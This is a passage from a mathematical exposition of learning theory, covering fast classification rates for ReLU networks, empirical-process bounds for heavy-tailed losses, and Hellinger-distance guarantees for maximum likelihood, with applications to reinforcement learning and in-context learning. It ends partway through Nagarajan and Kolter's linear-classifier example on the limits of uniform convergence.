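$$\Pr\big(|2\eta(X) - 1| < t\big) \;\le\; C t^q \qquad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

A larger $q$ means fewer ambiguous inputs, and $q = 0$ is no restriction.

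Let $h^*$ be the best possible classifier and $r$ the excess error rate of another classifier $h$. Wherever the two disagree, $h$ loses $|2\eta(x) - 1|$ on average. The disagreements at inputs with $|2\eta(x) - 1| \ge t$ therefore have probability at most $r/t$, and

$$\Pr(h \ne h^*) \;\le\; C t^q + \frac{r}{t} \;=\; (C + 1)\,r^{q/(q+1)} \qquad \text{for } t = r^{1/(q+1)}.$$

This probability bounds the variance of the difference in loss. For a finite class containing $h^*$, the localisation argument then gives an excess risk of order $n^{-(q+1)/(q+2)}$. This rate is $n^{-1/2}$ for $q = 0$ and $n^{-2/3}$ for $q = 1$, and it approaches $n^{-1}$ as $q$ grows.

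Kim, Ohn and Kim (2019), in *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification*, proved rates of this kind for sparse ReLU networks trained with the hinge loss $\max(1 - y f(x), 0)$, where $y = \pm 1$. If $\eta$ has $\beta$ bounded derivatives on $[0,1]^d$, the expected excess error rate is at most of order $n^{-\kappa}$, up to a power of $\log n$, with

$$\kappa = \frac{\beta(q+1)}{\beta(q+2)+d}.$$

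No method can achieve a larger exponent for every such $\eta$. For $\beta = 2$ and $d = 10$, the exponent is 1/7 with $q = 0$, 1/4 with $q = 1$ and 0.65 with $q = 10$.

The rate improves if few inputs lie near the decision boundary. Suppose that an input is within distance $\varepsilon$ of the boundary with probability at most of order $\varepsilon^\gamma$, and that the boundary consists of pieces with $\alpha$ bounded derivatives. The exponent is then

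$$\frac{\alpha(q+1)}{\alpha(q+2) + (d-1)(q+1)/\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$, $d = 10$ and $q = 1$, it rises from 1/6 at $\gamma = 1$ to 1/2 at $\gamma = 9$. As $\gamma \to \infty$, it tends to 2/3, a limit that does not depend on the dimension.

These results assume that training finds the smallest hinge loss among networks of a suitable size and sparsity. The suitable size and sparsity depend on the smoothness and noise exponents, which a developer does not know.

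Hu, Shang and Cheng (2020), in *Sharp Rate of Convergence for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, found a different way to obtain rates whose exponent does not depend on the dimension. They assume that a ReLU network, the teacher, exactly represents the difference between the input densities of the two classes, and they train a student ReLU network at least as large. If the probability that the teacher's output is within $t$ of zero shrinks in proportion to $t$, the student with the fewest training errors has an excess error rate of order $n^{-2/3}$ up to logarithms, and they prove a matching lower bound. If the classes do not overlap, the rate improves to $n^{-1}$.

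The logarithmic factor is of order $(\log n)^{d^2}$. For $d = 10$ and a million data points, this is about $10^{114}$, so the theorem gives no useful bound in that case. It does show that the exponent of $n$ in the rate need not get worse as the dimension grows when the true boundary is a small network.

### Unbounded losses and heavy tails

Hoeffding's inequality and the localised bound above both assume bounded losses. If the losses have exponential tails, van der Vaart and Wellner recover the localised bound by measuring functions and brackets with

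$$\|f\|_{P,B} = \Big(2\,P\big(e^{|f|} - 1 - |f|\big)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

If $|f|$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1/2, this size is 1, compared with an $L_2(P)$ norm of 0.71. If the mean is 1 or more, the size is infinite. *The Bernstein-Orlicz norm and deviation inequalities* (2011) imposes moment conditions of this kind only on the coarsest brackets and measures the finer ones in $L_2(P)$.

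For envelopes with heavier tails, the largest data point matters. *Maximal Inequalities for Separately Exchangeable Empirical Processes* (2025) restates a 2014 inequality of Chernozhukov and colleagues for classes with covering numbers at most $(A/\varepsilon)^v$, relative to the envelope and uniformly over distributions. If every function has $L_2(P)$ norm at most $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_n \;\lesssim\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{H}{n}} + \frac{H}{n}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\max_{i \le n} F(X_i)^2}, \qquad H = v\log\frac{A\|F\|_{P,2}}{\sigma}.$$

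For $v = 100$, $A = 10$, $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 100{,}000$, the two terms without the constant are about 0.05 and 0.03 if $F$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1. If instead $\Pr(F > t) = t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$, the term with the maximum rises to about 0.22 and is the larger of the two, even though the envelope has a finite variance.

Ding, Li and Xue (2024), in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, which they revised in November 2026, require only an integrable envelope. Let $H(x)$ now be the expected logarithm of twice the covering number at radius $x$, measured in $L_2$ on the sample. If every function has $L_2(P)$ norm at most $\sigma$, a simplified form of their bound is

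$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_n \;\lesssim\; \inf_{\varepsilon < \sigma}\Big\{\varepsilon + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\int_\varepsilon^\sigma \sqrt{H(x)}\,dx\Big\} + \inf_{M}\Big\{\frac{M\,H(\sigma)}{n} + P\big(F\,1\{F > M\}\big)\Big\}.$$

The cutoff $\varepsilon$, like $\varepsilon_0$ above, handles classes whose entropy integral diverges. The level $M$ balances the complexity of the class against the tail of the envelope. If $\Pr(F > t) = t^{-m}$, the best $M$ is of order $(n/H(\sigma))^{1/m}$, and the envelope part is of order $(H(\sigma)/n)^{1 - 1/m}$. With $H(\sigma) = 500$ and $n = 100{,}000$, $(H(\sigma)/n)^{1 - 1/m}$ is 0.03 for $m = 3$. It is 0.17 for $m = 1.5$, in which case the envelope has infinite variance. For $m = 3$, the earlier inequality has $H n^{-2/3}$ in place of $(H/n)^{2/3}$, which is larger by a factor of $H^{1/3}$.

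Ding and colleagues apply these tools to ReLU networks trained on noisy measurements with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to a threshold $\tau$ and linear beyond it, limiting the influence of outliers. They prove that large errors in the trained network have exponentially small probability for every large $\tau$, even if the noise has infinite variance. Earlier work had required a finite variance and a $\tau$ that was small relative to the sample size. They prove a similar result for quantile regression with no moment condition on the measurements.

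Least squares lacks this protection. Ding and colleagues bound the $L_2(P)$ error of the trained function when the noise has $m > 1$ finite moments and the class has sup-norm entropy exponent 1. If the class has no further useful structure, the error is of order $n^{-1/3}$ for $m \ge 3$, the usual rate for such a class, and of the slower order $n^{-1/4}$ for $m = 2$. Both rates leave out logarithms and the error of approximating the true function.

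Sub-Weibull envelopes lie between these cases. Their tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$ for some $\theta > 0$, up to a constant. *Higher-order Yurinskii coupling* (2026) gives a tail bound for such envelopes that covers independent data with different distributions. Its leading term depends only on the largest $L_2$ norm in the class, and the envelope affects only the remaining terms.

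Chang (2026), in *Worst-Case Maximal Inequalities for Heavy-tailed Random Vectors*, determines, up to universal constants, the largest possible expected maximum of a random vector's coordinate averages, given bounds on each coordinate's variance and on a moment of the vector's envelope. Averages of finitely many bracket endpoints have this form, so the same limit applies to any proof that controls them using only their variances and an envelope moment.

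## Maximum likelihood and the log loss

Language models and many other generative models learn by maximum likelihood. Training searches a class of probability distributions for the one that gives the observed data the highest probability, which is the same as minimising the average log loss, $-\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability (or density) the model gives to data point $x$. The log loss grows without limit as $p(x)$ falls to zero, so many classes of models have no integrable envelope, and the bounds in the previous section do not apply to them. Maximum likelihood still has a finite-sample guarantee, which needs only a count of upper brackets.

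### An infinite uniform deviation

Let the data be flips of a fair coin, and let the model $\theta$ give heads probability $\theta$, with $0 < \theta < 1$. If a fraction $\hat h$ of the sample is heads, the training loss and the expected loss of model $\theta$ differ by

$$P_n f_\theta - P f_\theta = \big(\hat h - \tfrac12\big)\log\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}.$$

Unless exactly half the flips are heads, this difference is unbounded as $\theta \to 0$, so the uniform deviation is infinite. Maximum likelihood still works here because it selects $\theta = \hat h$, which is close to one half.

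The models that make the deviation infinite give heads a probability near zero. Training on a sample with many heads never selects them, because their training loss is very large. Wald's consistency theorem uses the fact that a large loss can only rule a model out, but it gives no convergence rate. A language model has the same problem with rare tokens. If it gives the next token probability $10^{-9}$, its loss there is 20.7 nats, and a bound based on the range of the loss has to allow for the largest such value.

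### Hellinger distance and total variation

Let $p$ and $q$ be two probability densities. For discrete data such as tokens, the integrals below are sums. The total variation distance and the squared Hellinger distance are

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac12\int |p - q|, \qquad H^2(p,q) = \frac12\int\big(\sqrt p - \sqrt q\big)^2 = 1 - \int\sqrt{pq}.$$

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to the same event. Both distances lie between 0 and 1, and they satisfy $H^2 \le \mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt2\,H$. For a fair coin and a coin with 60% heads, $\mathrm{TV} = 0.1$ and $H^2 \approx 0.005$. Some authors leave out the factor $\tfrac12$ in $H^2$, but the constants below assume it.

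The integral $\int\sqrt{pq}$, called the affinity of $p$ and $q$, is 1 if the two distributions are the same and 0 if they never overlap. The affinity of $n$ independent draws is the $n$-th power of the affinity of one draw. For the two coins, it falls to about 0.006 after 1,000 flips, when the data are almost always enough to tell which coin produced them. In general, $n$ draws begin to distinguish two distributions when $H^2$ is about $1/n$.

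### The square-root argument

Suppose that the data are independent draws from a density $p_0$, that the class $\mathcal P$ contains $p_0$, and that $\hat p$ has the highest likelihood in $\mathcal P$. Choose upper brackets $u_1, \dots, u_N$, which are functions with total mass $\int u_j \le 1 + \varepsilon$ such that each density $p$ in $\mathcal P$ satisfies $p \le u_j$ everywhere for some $j$. The brackets can be slightly too large to be probability densities.

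1. **Apply Markov's inequality to the square root of the likelihood ratio.** For a fixed $u$, independence gives
$$\mathbb E\prod_{i=1}^n \sqrt{\frac{u(X_i)}{p_0(X_i)}} = \Big(\int\sqrt{p_0\,u}\Big)^n.$$
The product therefore exceeds $N/\delta$ times its expected value with probability at most $\delta/N$.

2. **Take a union bound.** With probability at least $1 - \delta$, this happens for none of the $N$ functions.

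3. **Use the maximum.** Let $\hat u$ be an upper bracket that lies above $\hat p$. On the sample, $\prod \hat u(X_i) \ge \prod \hat p(X_i) \ge \prod p_0(X_i)$, so the product in step 1 is at least 1 for $\hat u$. Hence
$$1 \le \frac N\delta\Big(\int\sqrt{p_0\,\hat u}\Big)^n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log\int\sqrt{p_0\,\hat u} \le \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

4. **Convert to Hellinger distance.** Since $\hat u$ has mass at most $1 + \varepsilon$ and $1 - a \le -\log a$,
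$$H^2(p_0,\hat u) \;\le\; 1 + \frac\varepsilon2 - \int\sqrt{p_0\,\hat u} \;\le\; \frac\varepsilon2 + \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

5. **Return to the estimate.** Because $\hat u \ge \hat p$, we have $(\sqrt{\hat u} - \sqrt{\hat p})^2 \le \hat u - \hat p$, which integrates to at most $\varepsilon$. So $H^2(\hat u,\hat p) \le \varepsilon/2$, and the triangle inequality gives
$$H^2(p_0,\hat p) \;\le\; 2\varepsilon + \frac{2\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

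The proof doesn't need a bound on the log loss, so it holds even if some candidate models give probability zero to possible outcomes. For a finite class we can take $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\hat u = \hat p$, and skip the last step. With 1,024 candidate models and 1,000 data points, $H^2$ is then at most 0.0099 with 95% confidence, so the fitted model's probability for any event is off by at most 0.14.

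The argument needs the square root because the expected square root of $p/p_0$ is $1 - H^2(p_0,p)$, which falls below 1 by exactly the quantity we want to bound. The ratio itself has expected value at most 1 for every density $p$, near or far from $p_0$, so applying Markov's inequality to it would not separate good models from bad ones. The square root also explains the rate of $1/n$, which the localisation argument obtained only under a variance condition.

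Training does not have to maximize the likelihood exactly. If the average log loss of $\hat p$ on the sample is at most $\eta$ above that of $p_0$, the bound in step 4 grows by $\eta/2$.

### Why only upper brackets matter

Step 3 requires a function whose likelihood is at least as high as that of $\hat p$ on every sample, and the upper bracket $\hat u$ is such a function. The argument does not use the lower endpoint of the density bracket, so $\hat p$ may be zero where $\hat u$ is positive. The lower endpoint of the corresponding loss bracket is $-\log \hat u$, and the argument resembles Kakade's use of lower brackets for thresholds.

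Covering the class with finitely many small balls in total variation is not enough to make maximum likelihood consistent. Let the true density be uniform on $[0,1]$, and let the class also contain every density that spreads 99% of its mass evenly over $[0,\tfrac12]$ and puts the other 1% on narrow spikes around finitely many points. Two balls of radius 0.01 cover this class. But if we place spikes on the sample points in the right half, we can make the likelihood as high as we like by narrowing them. However large the sample is, some density at total variation distance of about one half from the truth therefore has a higher likelihood than the truth. No finite set of upper brackets with finite mass covers the class, because the spikes can be anywhere and arbitrarily tall.

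### Counting upper brackets for networks

Classifiers and language models usually use the softmax function to turn a vector of scores $z$, one per possible answer, into probabilities proportional to $e^{z_k}$. If every score changes by at most $\eta$, every probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. So if $\eta$-balls in the sup norm cover the score functions, multiplying the probabilities at each centre by $e^{2\eta}$ gives upper brackets of mass $e^{2\eta}$. The sup-norm covering bounds for networks therefore also bound the number of brackets, and very small probabilities do not increase that number.

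Counting the functions that 32-bit weights can represent is simpler still. With $p$ weights it gives

$$H^2(p_0,\hat p) \;\le\; \frac{22.2\,p + \log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $H^2$ is now the average over inputs of the squared distance between the true and predicted distributions of the answer. For the transformer with 20,006 parameters from the section on parametric classes and 100 million independent examples, the bound is 0.0044. It is vacuous for any network with more than one weight per 22 examples, and certificates for real language models need the other methods in the next section.

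### From one bracket size to many

The argument above uses brackets of a single size, which makes it simple but not always sharp. Wong and Shen proved a sharper theorem in 1995 by replacing the count at one size with a bracketing integral in Hellinger distance, restricted to densities near $p_0$. If that integral up to $\delta$ is at most a small multiple of $\sqrt n\,\delta^2$, then with high probability every density at distance $\delta$ or more from $p_0$ has a likelihood smaller than that of $p_0$ by a factor exponential in $n\delta^2$. Van de Geer's 2000 book has related bounds.

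Bounded monotone densities on an interval have bracketing entropy that grows like $1/\varepsilon$. For this class, the single-size argument bounds $H^2$ at order $n^{-1/2}$, and Wong and Shen's theorem improves the bound to order $n^{-2/3}$. Hellinger distance suits the bracketing integral because it is, up to a constant, the $L_2$ distance between $\sqrt p$ and $\sqrt q$. The square root of a density always has $L_2$ norm 1, so the functions we bracket are square-integrable.

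Statisticians still use the 1995 theorem. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) applies it because the estimator picks the alternative with the largest likelihood, so the proof must control all the alternatives together, and comparing $p_0$ with one at a time is not enough.

In 2003 and 2006, Tong Zhang used upper brackets to analyse Bayesian and related estimators. Agarwal and colleagues adapted this style of proof to reinforcement learning in 2020, and later papers in that field build on their version.

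For models that predict $y$ from $x$, *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy* (2021) measures brackets by their Hellinger size averaged over $x$. Constructing such brackets would require the distribution of $x$, which a developer does not know. A developer can still use maximum likelihood, because the brackets are needed only for the proof.

### Data from changing or dependent sources

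The data need not share one distribution. Suppose that $X_i$ has density $p_i$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of the $p_i$. If we compare $u$ with $\bar p$, the expected value in step 1 becomes a product of $n$ different integrals, and the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^n \int p_i\sqrt{u/\bar p} \;\le\; \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int p_i\sqrt{u/\bar p}\Big)^n = \Big(\int\sqrt{\bar p\,u}\Big)^n.$$

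The rest of the proof is unchanged, so maximum likelihood estimates the average distribution if the class contains it. *An Empirical Bayes Perspective on Heteroskedastic Mean Estimation* (2026) gives a bound of this kind with local Hellinger brackets and applies it to mixtures of normal densities that share a mean but differ in variance.

Dependence is no obstacle either when the model predicts each $y_i$ from an input $x_i$ that may depend on everything before it. Dividing each factor in step 1 by its expected value given the past produces a product with mean 1, and Markov's inequality applies as before. In this setting, Wu, Uehara and Sun (2023), in *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees*, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

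$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb E_{x \sim \mathcal D_i}\,\mathrm{TV}^2\big(\hat p(\cdot\,|\,x),\,p_0(\cdot\,|\,x)\big) \;\le\; \frac{10}{n}\log\frac{N_{[\,]}\big(1/(n|\mathcal Y|)\big)}{\delta},$$

where $\mathcal D_i$ is the distribution of $x_i$ given the past, $|\mathcal Y|$ is the volume of the set of possible answers, and the brackets are in the sup norm.

A long text fits this description if $x_i$ is the text so far and $y_i$ is the next token. But the earlier tokens then determine $x_i$ completely, so the bound covers only the contexts in the training text. To get a guarantee for new documents, we have to treat each document as one data point.

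### Learning in an environment

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses actions in an environment and collects rewards. Model-based methods fit the environment's transition probabilities by maximum likelihood and plan with the fitted model. Suppose the fitted transitions are within $\tau$ of the true ones in total variation, on average over the states the agent visits. Then we can simulate both environments together so that they separate with probability at most $\tau$ at each step. If the total reward over $T$ steps is between 0 and 1, its expected value differs between the two environments by at most $T\tau$. For example, if $H^2$ is $10^{-6}$, then $\tau$ is at most 0.0014, and the expected reward of a 100-step plan differs by at most 0.14.

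Developers often want to evaluate one policy (a rule for choosing actions) using data collected under another. Wu and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of a policy's total reward from such data. Their method works backwards from the last step, fitting a model at each step by maximum likelihood. It fits each model to sums of the observed reward and a sample from the model for the following step.

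Their bound on the total variation error has the form

$$\sqrt{C}\;T\,\sqrt{\frac{10\,T\,\log(NT/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ measures how much larger the models' errors can be under the new policy than under the data. The class must also contain every target distribution that the method constructs. With $C = 1$, $T = 20$ and $\log(NT/\delta) = 100$, an error of 0.1 takes 800 million data points.

Experiments need far less data. In a simulated 20-step task, Wu and colleagues trained on about 400,000 transitions. A Gaussian mixture model reached a total variation error of about 0.04 at the first step, compared with 0.60 for quantile regression, a standard alternative. The comparison favoured the mixture model because the true reward distribution was also a Gaussian mixture.

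Agents that collect their own data also need to know which models remain plausible. Although Markov's inequality for the plain likelihood ratio could not separate good models from bad, it does show that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ no density in the class has a log-likelihood more than $n\varepsilon + \log(N/\delta)$ above that of $p_0$. An agent can therefore keep every model whose log-likelihood is within this margin of the maximum. The true model is then among them, and by the square-root argument the others are close to it in Hellinger distance.

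Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, build such sets for the distribution of future cost, and their agent acts on the most favourable model in the set. For costs between 0 and 1 with means $\bar f$ and $\bar g$ under two distributions, they use an inequality that implies

$$|\bar f - \bar g| \;\le\; 2H\sqrt{\bar f + \bar g}.$$

With $H^2 = 0.001$, this allows an error of about 0.065 when the true mean cost is one half, but only 0.004 when it is zero. Over $K$ rounds, the agent's total excess cost grows like $\sqrt{K V^*}$ plus a logarithmic term, instead of like $\sqrt K$, where $V^*$ is the lowest achievable cost. Fitting the distribution by likelihood thus improves decisions that depend only on its mean. The guarantee is statistical, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that searching the set is computationally hard for infinite classes.

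In games, the opponent may also react to the agent's policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, measure how far the agent's return falls short of what the best fixed policy would have achieved, counting the opponent's reactions to that policy. Their algorithm, OPO-OMLE, keeps this shortfall at order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes if the opponent reacts only to the current policy, always in the same way, and similarly to similar policies. Against an opponent with unlimited memory, any learner's shortfall can grow in proportion to $K$.

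### Pretraining and in-context learning

A language model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, model pretraining data as a mixture of tasks $\theta$ drawn from a density $\pi$. They assume that the trained model makes Bayesian predictions with prior $\pi$, and ask how quickly the posterior concentrates on the true task $\theta^*$ as the prompt grows.

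Their measure of error includes the affinity from the square-root argument as a special case. Let $A_T(\theta)$ be the affinity between the distributions of $T$ examples under $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. On average over the model's beliefs after $T$ examples,

$$-\frac2T\log A_T(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{3}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\Big(\frac{\log T}{T}\Big).$$

The term $\log(1/\pi(\theta^*))$ replaces $\log N$ and equals it for a uniform prior on $N$ tasks. The remaining terms come partly from upper brackets. Azizian and Hasan group nearby tasks so that, after every possible history, the pointwise maximum of a group's densities for the next example has total mass at most $1 + \varepsilon$. They do this on a bounded set of tasks and examples and handle the tails separately, so the examples may depend on one another and the prior may have heavy tails.

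A heavy-tailed $\pi$ helps with unusual tasks. If $\theta^* = 10$ and $\pi$ is the standard normal density, $\log(1/\pi(\theta^*))$ is about 51. For a Student $t$ density with three degrees of freedom it is about 8, so the leading term is about a sixth as large for the same prompt.

Heavy tails in $\pi$ also make it harder for pretraining to generalise to new tasks. Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between the pretraining loss and the expected loss on new tasks, and their bound falls like $1/\sqrt m$ with the number $m$ of pretraining tasks. At very high confidence the bound contains a factor $\delta^{-1/q}$, where $q$ is the number of finite moments of $\pi$. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this factor is 1,000 if $q = 2$ and about 4 if $q = 10$.

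Their transformers, trained on simulated linear regression tasks, followed the same pattern. With unlimited pretraining tasks, heavier-tailed priors gave lower errors on test tasks far from the centre of the prior, but this advantage disappeared with few pretraining tasks. These results concern small numerical problems, so applying them to text is an extrapolation.

### When the class does not contain the truth

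No network represents the distribution of human text exactly. The square-root argument still works if we compare $\hat p$ with some fixed density $p^*$ in the class, because $\hat p$ has at least the likelihood of $p^*$. The bound becomes

$$H^2(p_0,\hat u) \;\le\; \frac\varepsilon2 + \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n} + \frac12\,P_n\log\frac{p_0}{p^*}.$$

By the ordinary law of large numbers, the last term approaches half the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p^*)$, if that is finite. The term can therefore stay large even when $p^*$ is close to $p_0$ in Hellinger distance.

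Suppose one word in 1,000 of a text is misspelt. Model A predicts everything else perfectly but gives misspellings probability zero, and model B is mediocre but gives every word positive probability. Model A has $H^2 = 0.0005$ per word, but its likelihood drops to zero at the first misspelling, and maximum likelihood then selects model B. Azizian and Hasan find a similar effect in prompts. If the true task has prior density zero, their bound gains a divergence term that does not vanish as the prompt grows.

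Sieve maximum likelihood maximises the likelihood over a class $\mathcal P_n$ that grows with the sample. The standard theorem, in van der Vaart and Wellner's textbook, assumes that some $p_n$ in $\mathcal P_n$ approximates $p_0$ with a bounded ratio $p_0/p_n$. Normal densities with different means already violate this. Kaji (2026), in *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm*, relaxes the condition. For a rate $\delta_n$, and up to constants, Kaji assumes:

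- $H(p_0,p_n) \le \delta_n$.
- $P_0\big[(\log\frac{p_0}{p_n})^2\,1\{p_0 > 4p_n\}\big] \le \delta_n^2$, where $P_0$ is the expectation under $p_0$.
- The Hellinger bracketing integral of the part of $\mathcal P_n$ near $p_0$, taken up to $\delta_n$, is at most $\sqrt n\,\delta_n^2$.
- The average log loss of $\hat p_n$ on the sample exceeds that of $p_n$ by at most $\delta_n^2$.

Then $H(p_0,\hat p_n)$ is of order at most $\max(\delta_n, n^{-1/2})$ in probability. The second condition restricts only one density in each class, and only where that density underestimates $p_0$ by a factor of more than 4. If $p_0$ is standard normal and $p_n$ is normal with mean 0.1 and variance 1, the ratio $p_0/p_n$ is unbounded, but it exceeds 4 with probability about $10^{-43}$ under $p_0$.

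Kaji's proof uses a 1993 device of Birgé and Massart, which replaces each density $p$ by the average $(p_0 + p)/2$. This average is never less than half of $p_0$, so its log-likelihood ratio to $p_0$ cannot fall below $-\log 2$, even where $p$ is nearly zero. Averaging shrinks the Hellinger distance to $p_0$ by at most a constant factor, and because the logarithm is concave, if $p$ has high likelihood, so does its average with $p_0$.

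### From Hellinger distance to expected log loss

The expected log loss of $\hat p$ exceeds the smallest possible value, that of $p_0$, by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,\hat p)$. Kaji proves that for any density $p$

$$2H^2(p_0,p) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p) \;\le\; 6H^2(p_0,p) + P_0\Big[\log\frac{p_0}{p}\;1\{p_0 > 4p\}\Big],$$

and that the divergence is also at least a third of the last term. A small expected excess log loss therefore always implies a small Hellinger distance. The converse holds, up to a constant factor, exactly when the last term is at most a constant times $H^2$.

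Hellinger distance limits how often a model badly underestimates a probability, but not how large the log loss is when it does. The event $p_0 > 4p$ has probability at most $8H^2$, so if $H^2 = 0.001$, it happens on at most 0.8% of new data. But the loss there can be infinite. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.001, there is a 37% chance of seeing no heads in 1,000 flips, and maximum likelihood then gives heads probability zero. The fitted model has $H^2$ of about 0.0005 and infinite expected log loss.

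The ratio of the divergence to $H^2$ can also grow without bound when every loss is finite. In one of Kaji's examples, $p_0$ is uniform on $(0,1)$, and $p_\theta$ equals $\theta$ on $(0,\theta]$ and $1+\theta$ on the rest of the interval. At $\theta = 0.0001$ the divergence is about 17 times $H^2$, and the ratio grows like $2\log(1/\theta)$ as $\theta$ approaches 0.

If $p_0$ is never more than $W$ times $p$, Kaji's inequality gives $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p) \le (6 + 8\log W)\,H^2(p_0,p)$. A developer can enforce this bound on the ratio by mixing the model's predictions with the uniform distribution. With 100,000 possible tokens and a weight of $10^{-6}$ on the uniform distribution, $\log W$ is at most about 25.3, and mixing adds at most $10^{-6}$ to $H^2$. If $H^2 = 0.001$ per token before mixing, the mixed model's excess log loss is at most about 0.21 nats per token.

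The factor $\log W$ is much larger for whole responses. A model that halves the probability of each of 1,000 tokens underestimates the response by a factor of $2^{1000}$, so $\log W$ is at least 693. According to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), the best known finite-sample bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence for general classes includes such a factor, while the bound based on Hellinger distance does not. The paper therefore analyzes pretraining in terms of coverage, the probability that a response from the data distribution is at least $M$ times less likely under the model. By the same reasoning as for the factor of 4, this probability is at most $2H^2/(1 - 1/\sqrt M)^2$. Coverage matters more than the average log loss for later training that samples on the order of $M$ responses per prompt and reinforces the good ones, because the model is unlikely to sample a response whose probability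 it underestimates by much more than $M$.

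## Overparameterised networks

A network is overparameterised if it has more weights than training examples. For such networks, bounds that count the brackets of the whole class are usually vacuous, and some researchers have argued that no uniform bound can explain why these networks generalise. The guarantees that give useful numbers for large models mostly cover a simplified copy of the model or use extra data.

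### A million parameters

The section on finite-sample bounds used a class of losses between 0 and 1 with 100 parameters in a ball of radius 10 and Lipschitz constant 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 100{,}000$, its one-scale bound was 0.075. With a million parameters, the bracketing entropy is at most $10^6\log 4{,}001 \approx 8.3$ million, and the bound is

$$0.01 + \sqrt{\frac{8.3 \times 10^6 + \log 80}{200{,}000}} \;\approx\; 6.4.$$

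The uniform deviation of such a class cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound only to about 5.2. Getting it below 1 takes at least 3.7 million data points, even with the best $\varepsilon$, and reducing the deviation term to 0.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ takes about 415 million.

The strong uniform law still holds for this class because its bracketing numbers are finite at every $\varepsilon$, even though there may be $10^{3{,}600{,}000}$ brackets at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. But the law allows arbitrarily slow convergence, so it gives no guarantee at $n = 100{,}000$.

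### Random labels

A vacuous upper bound doesn't prove that the deviation is large, but a 2017 experiment gave stronger evidence that it is. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten categories, after replacing every label with a random one. The networks still reached zero training error, although any classifier is wrong 90% of the time on average on new images with random labels. The same networks generalise well when they train on the true labels.

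Suppose a class of classifiers can fit every labelling of $2n$ typical inputs, and we draw two samples of size $n$. Some classifier in the class is right on the whole first sample and wrong on the whole second one. Its error rates on the two samples differ by 1, so the uniform deviations on the two samples add up to at least 1. Both samples have the same distribution, so the expected uniform deviation at sample size $n$ is at least one half. This holds even if the labels in the data are all correct and training always finds a good classifier.

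A useful uniform bound therefore has to cover a smaller class, containing only models that training is likely to produce. After 2017 many researchers tried to describe that class by the size of the models' weights.

### Bounds that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on networks of depth five and width 1,024. They trained the networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using stochastic gradient descent with one example per step. They stopped training when the score of the correct digit exceeded every other score by at least 10 on 99% of the examples.

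As the number $n$ of training examples grew, the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. But the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least like $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the layers' spectral norms (the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input) grew about in proportion to $n$. The bounds, which increase with these quantities, grew at least like $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of 2.7 and the bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches.

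### The tightest possible uniform bound

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any choice of class could work. They defined the tightest possible bound for a training algorithm, a distribution $P$ and a failure probability $\delta$ as follows.

1. Choose a collection $G$ of datasets of size $n$ that has probability at least $1-\delta$.
2. Let $\mathcal{F}_G$ contain the loss of every model that the algorithm produces from a dataset in $G$.
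3. Find the largest value of $|P_n f - P f|$ over all $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_G$ and all datasets in $G$.

The tightest bound is the smallest value over all choices of $G$. Removing any model from $\mathcal{F}_G$ would leave out one that training can produce from a dataset in $G$. The definition allows full knowledge of $P$ and of the algorithm, which nobody has in practice, so if this bound is near 1, every two-sided uniform bound for the algorithm is vacuous.

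### A linear classifier with a mirror image

Their main example needs only a linear classifier. In its simplest form, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input has one signal coordinate, equal to $2y/\sqrt n$, and a vector $z$ of $D$ noise coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and variance $32/D$. Training starts from zero weights and takes a single gradient step that raises $y$ times the output on every example. This gives the signal weight $2\sqrt n$ and the noise weights $\sum_i y_i z_i$, so the output at a new input is

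$$4y + \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n y_i z_i\Big)\cdot z.$$

The last term has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/D}$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $D = 1{,}000{,}000$, the standard deviation is about 1.0, so the term is almost never large enough to cancel the signal of size 4, and the error rate on new data is about 0.004%.

On a training example, the sum contains that example's own noise vector. Since $z_i \cdot z_i$ is close to 32, the label times the output is about $4 + 32 = 36$, so the classifier is right on every training example.

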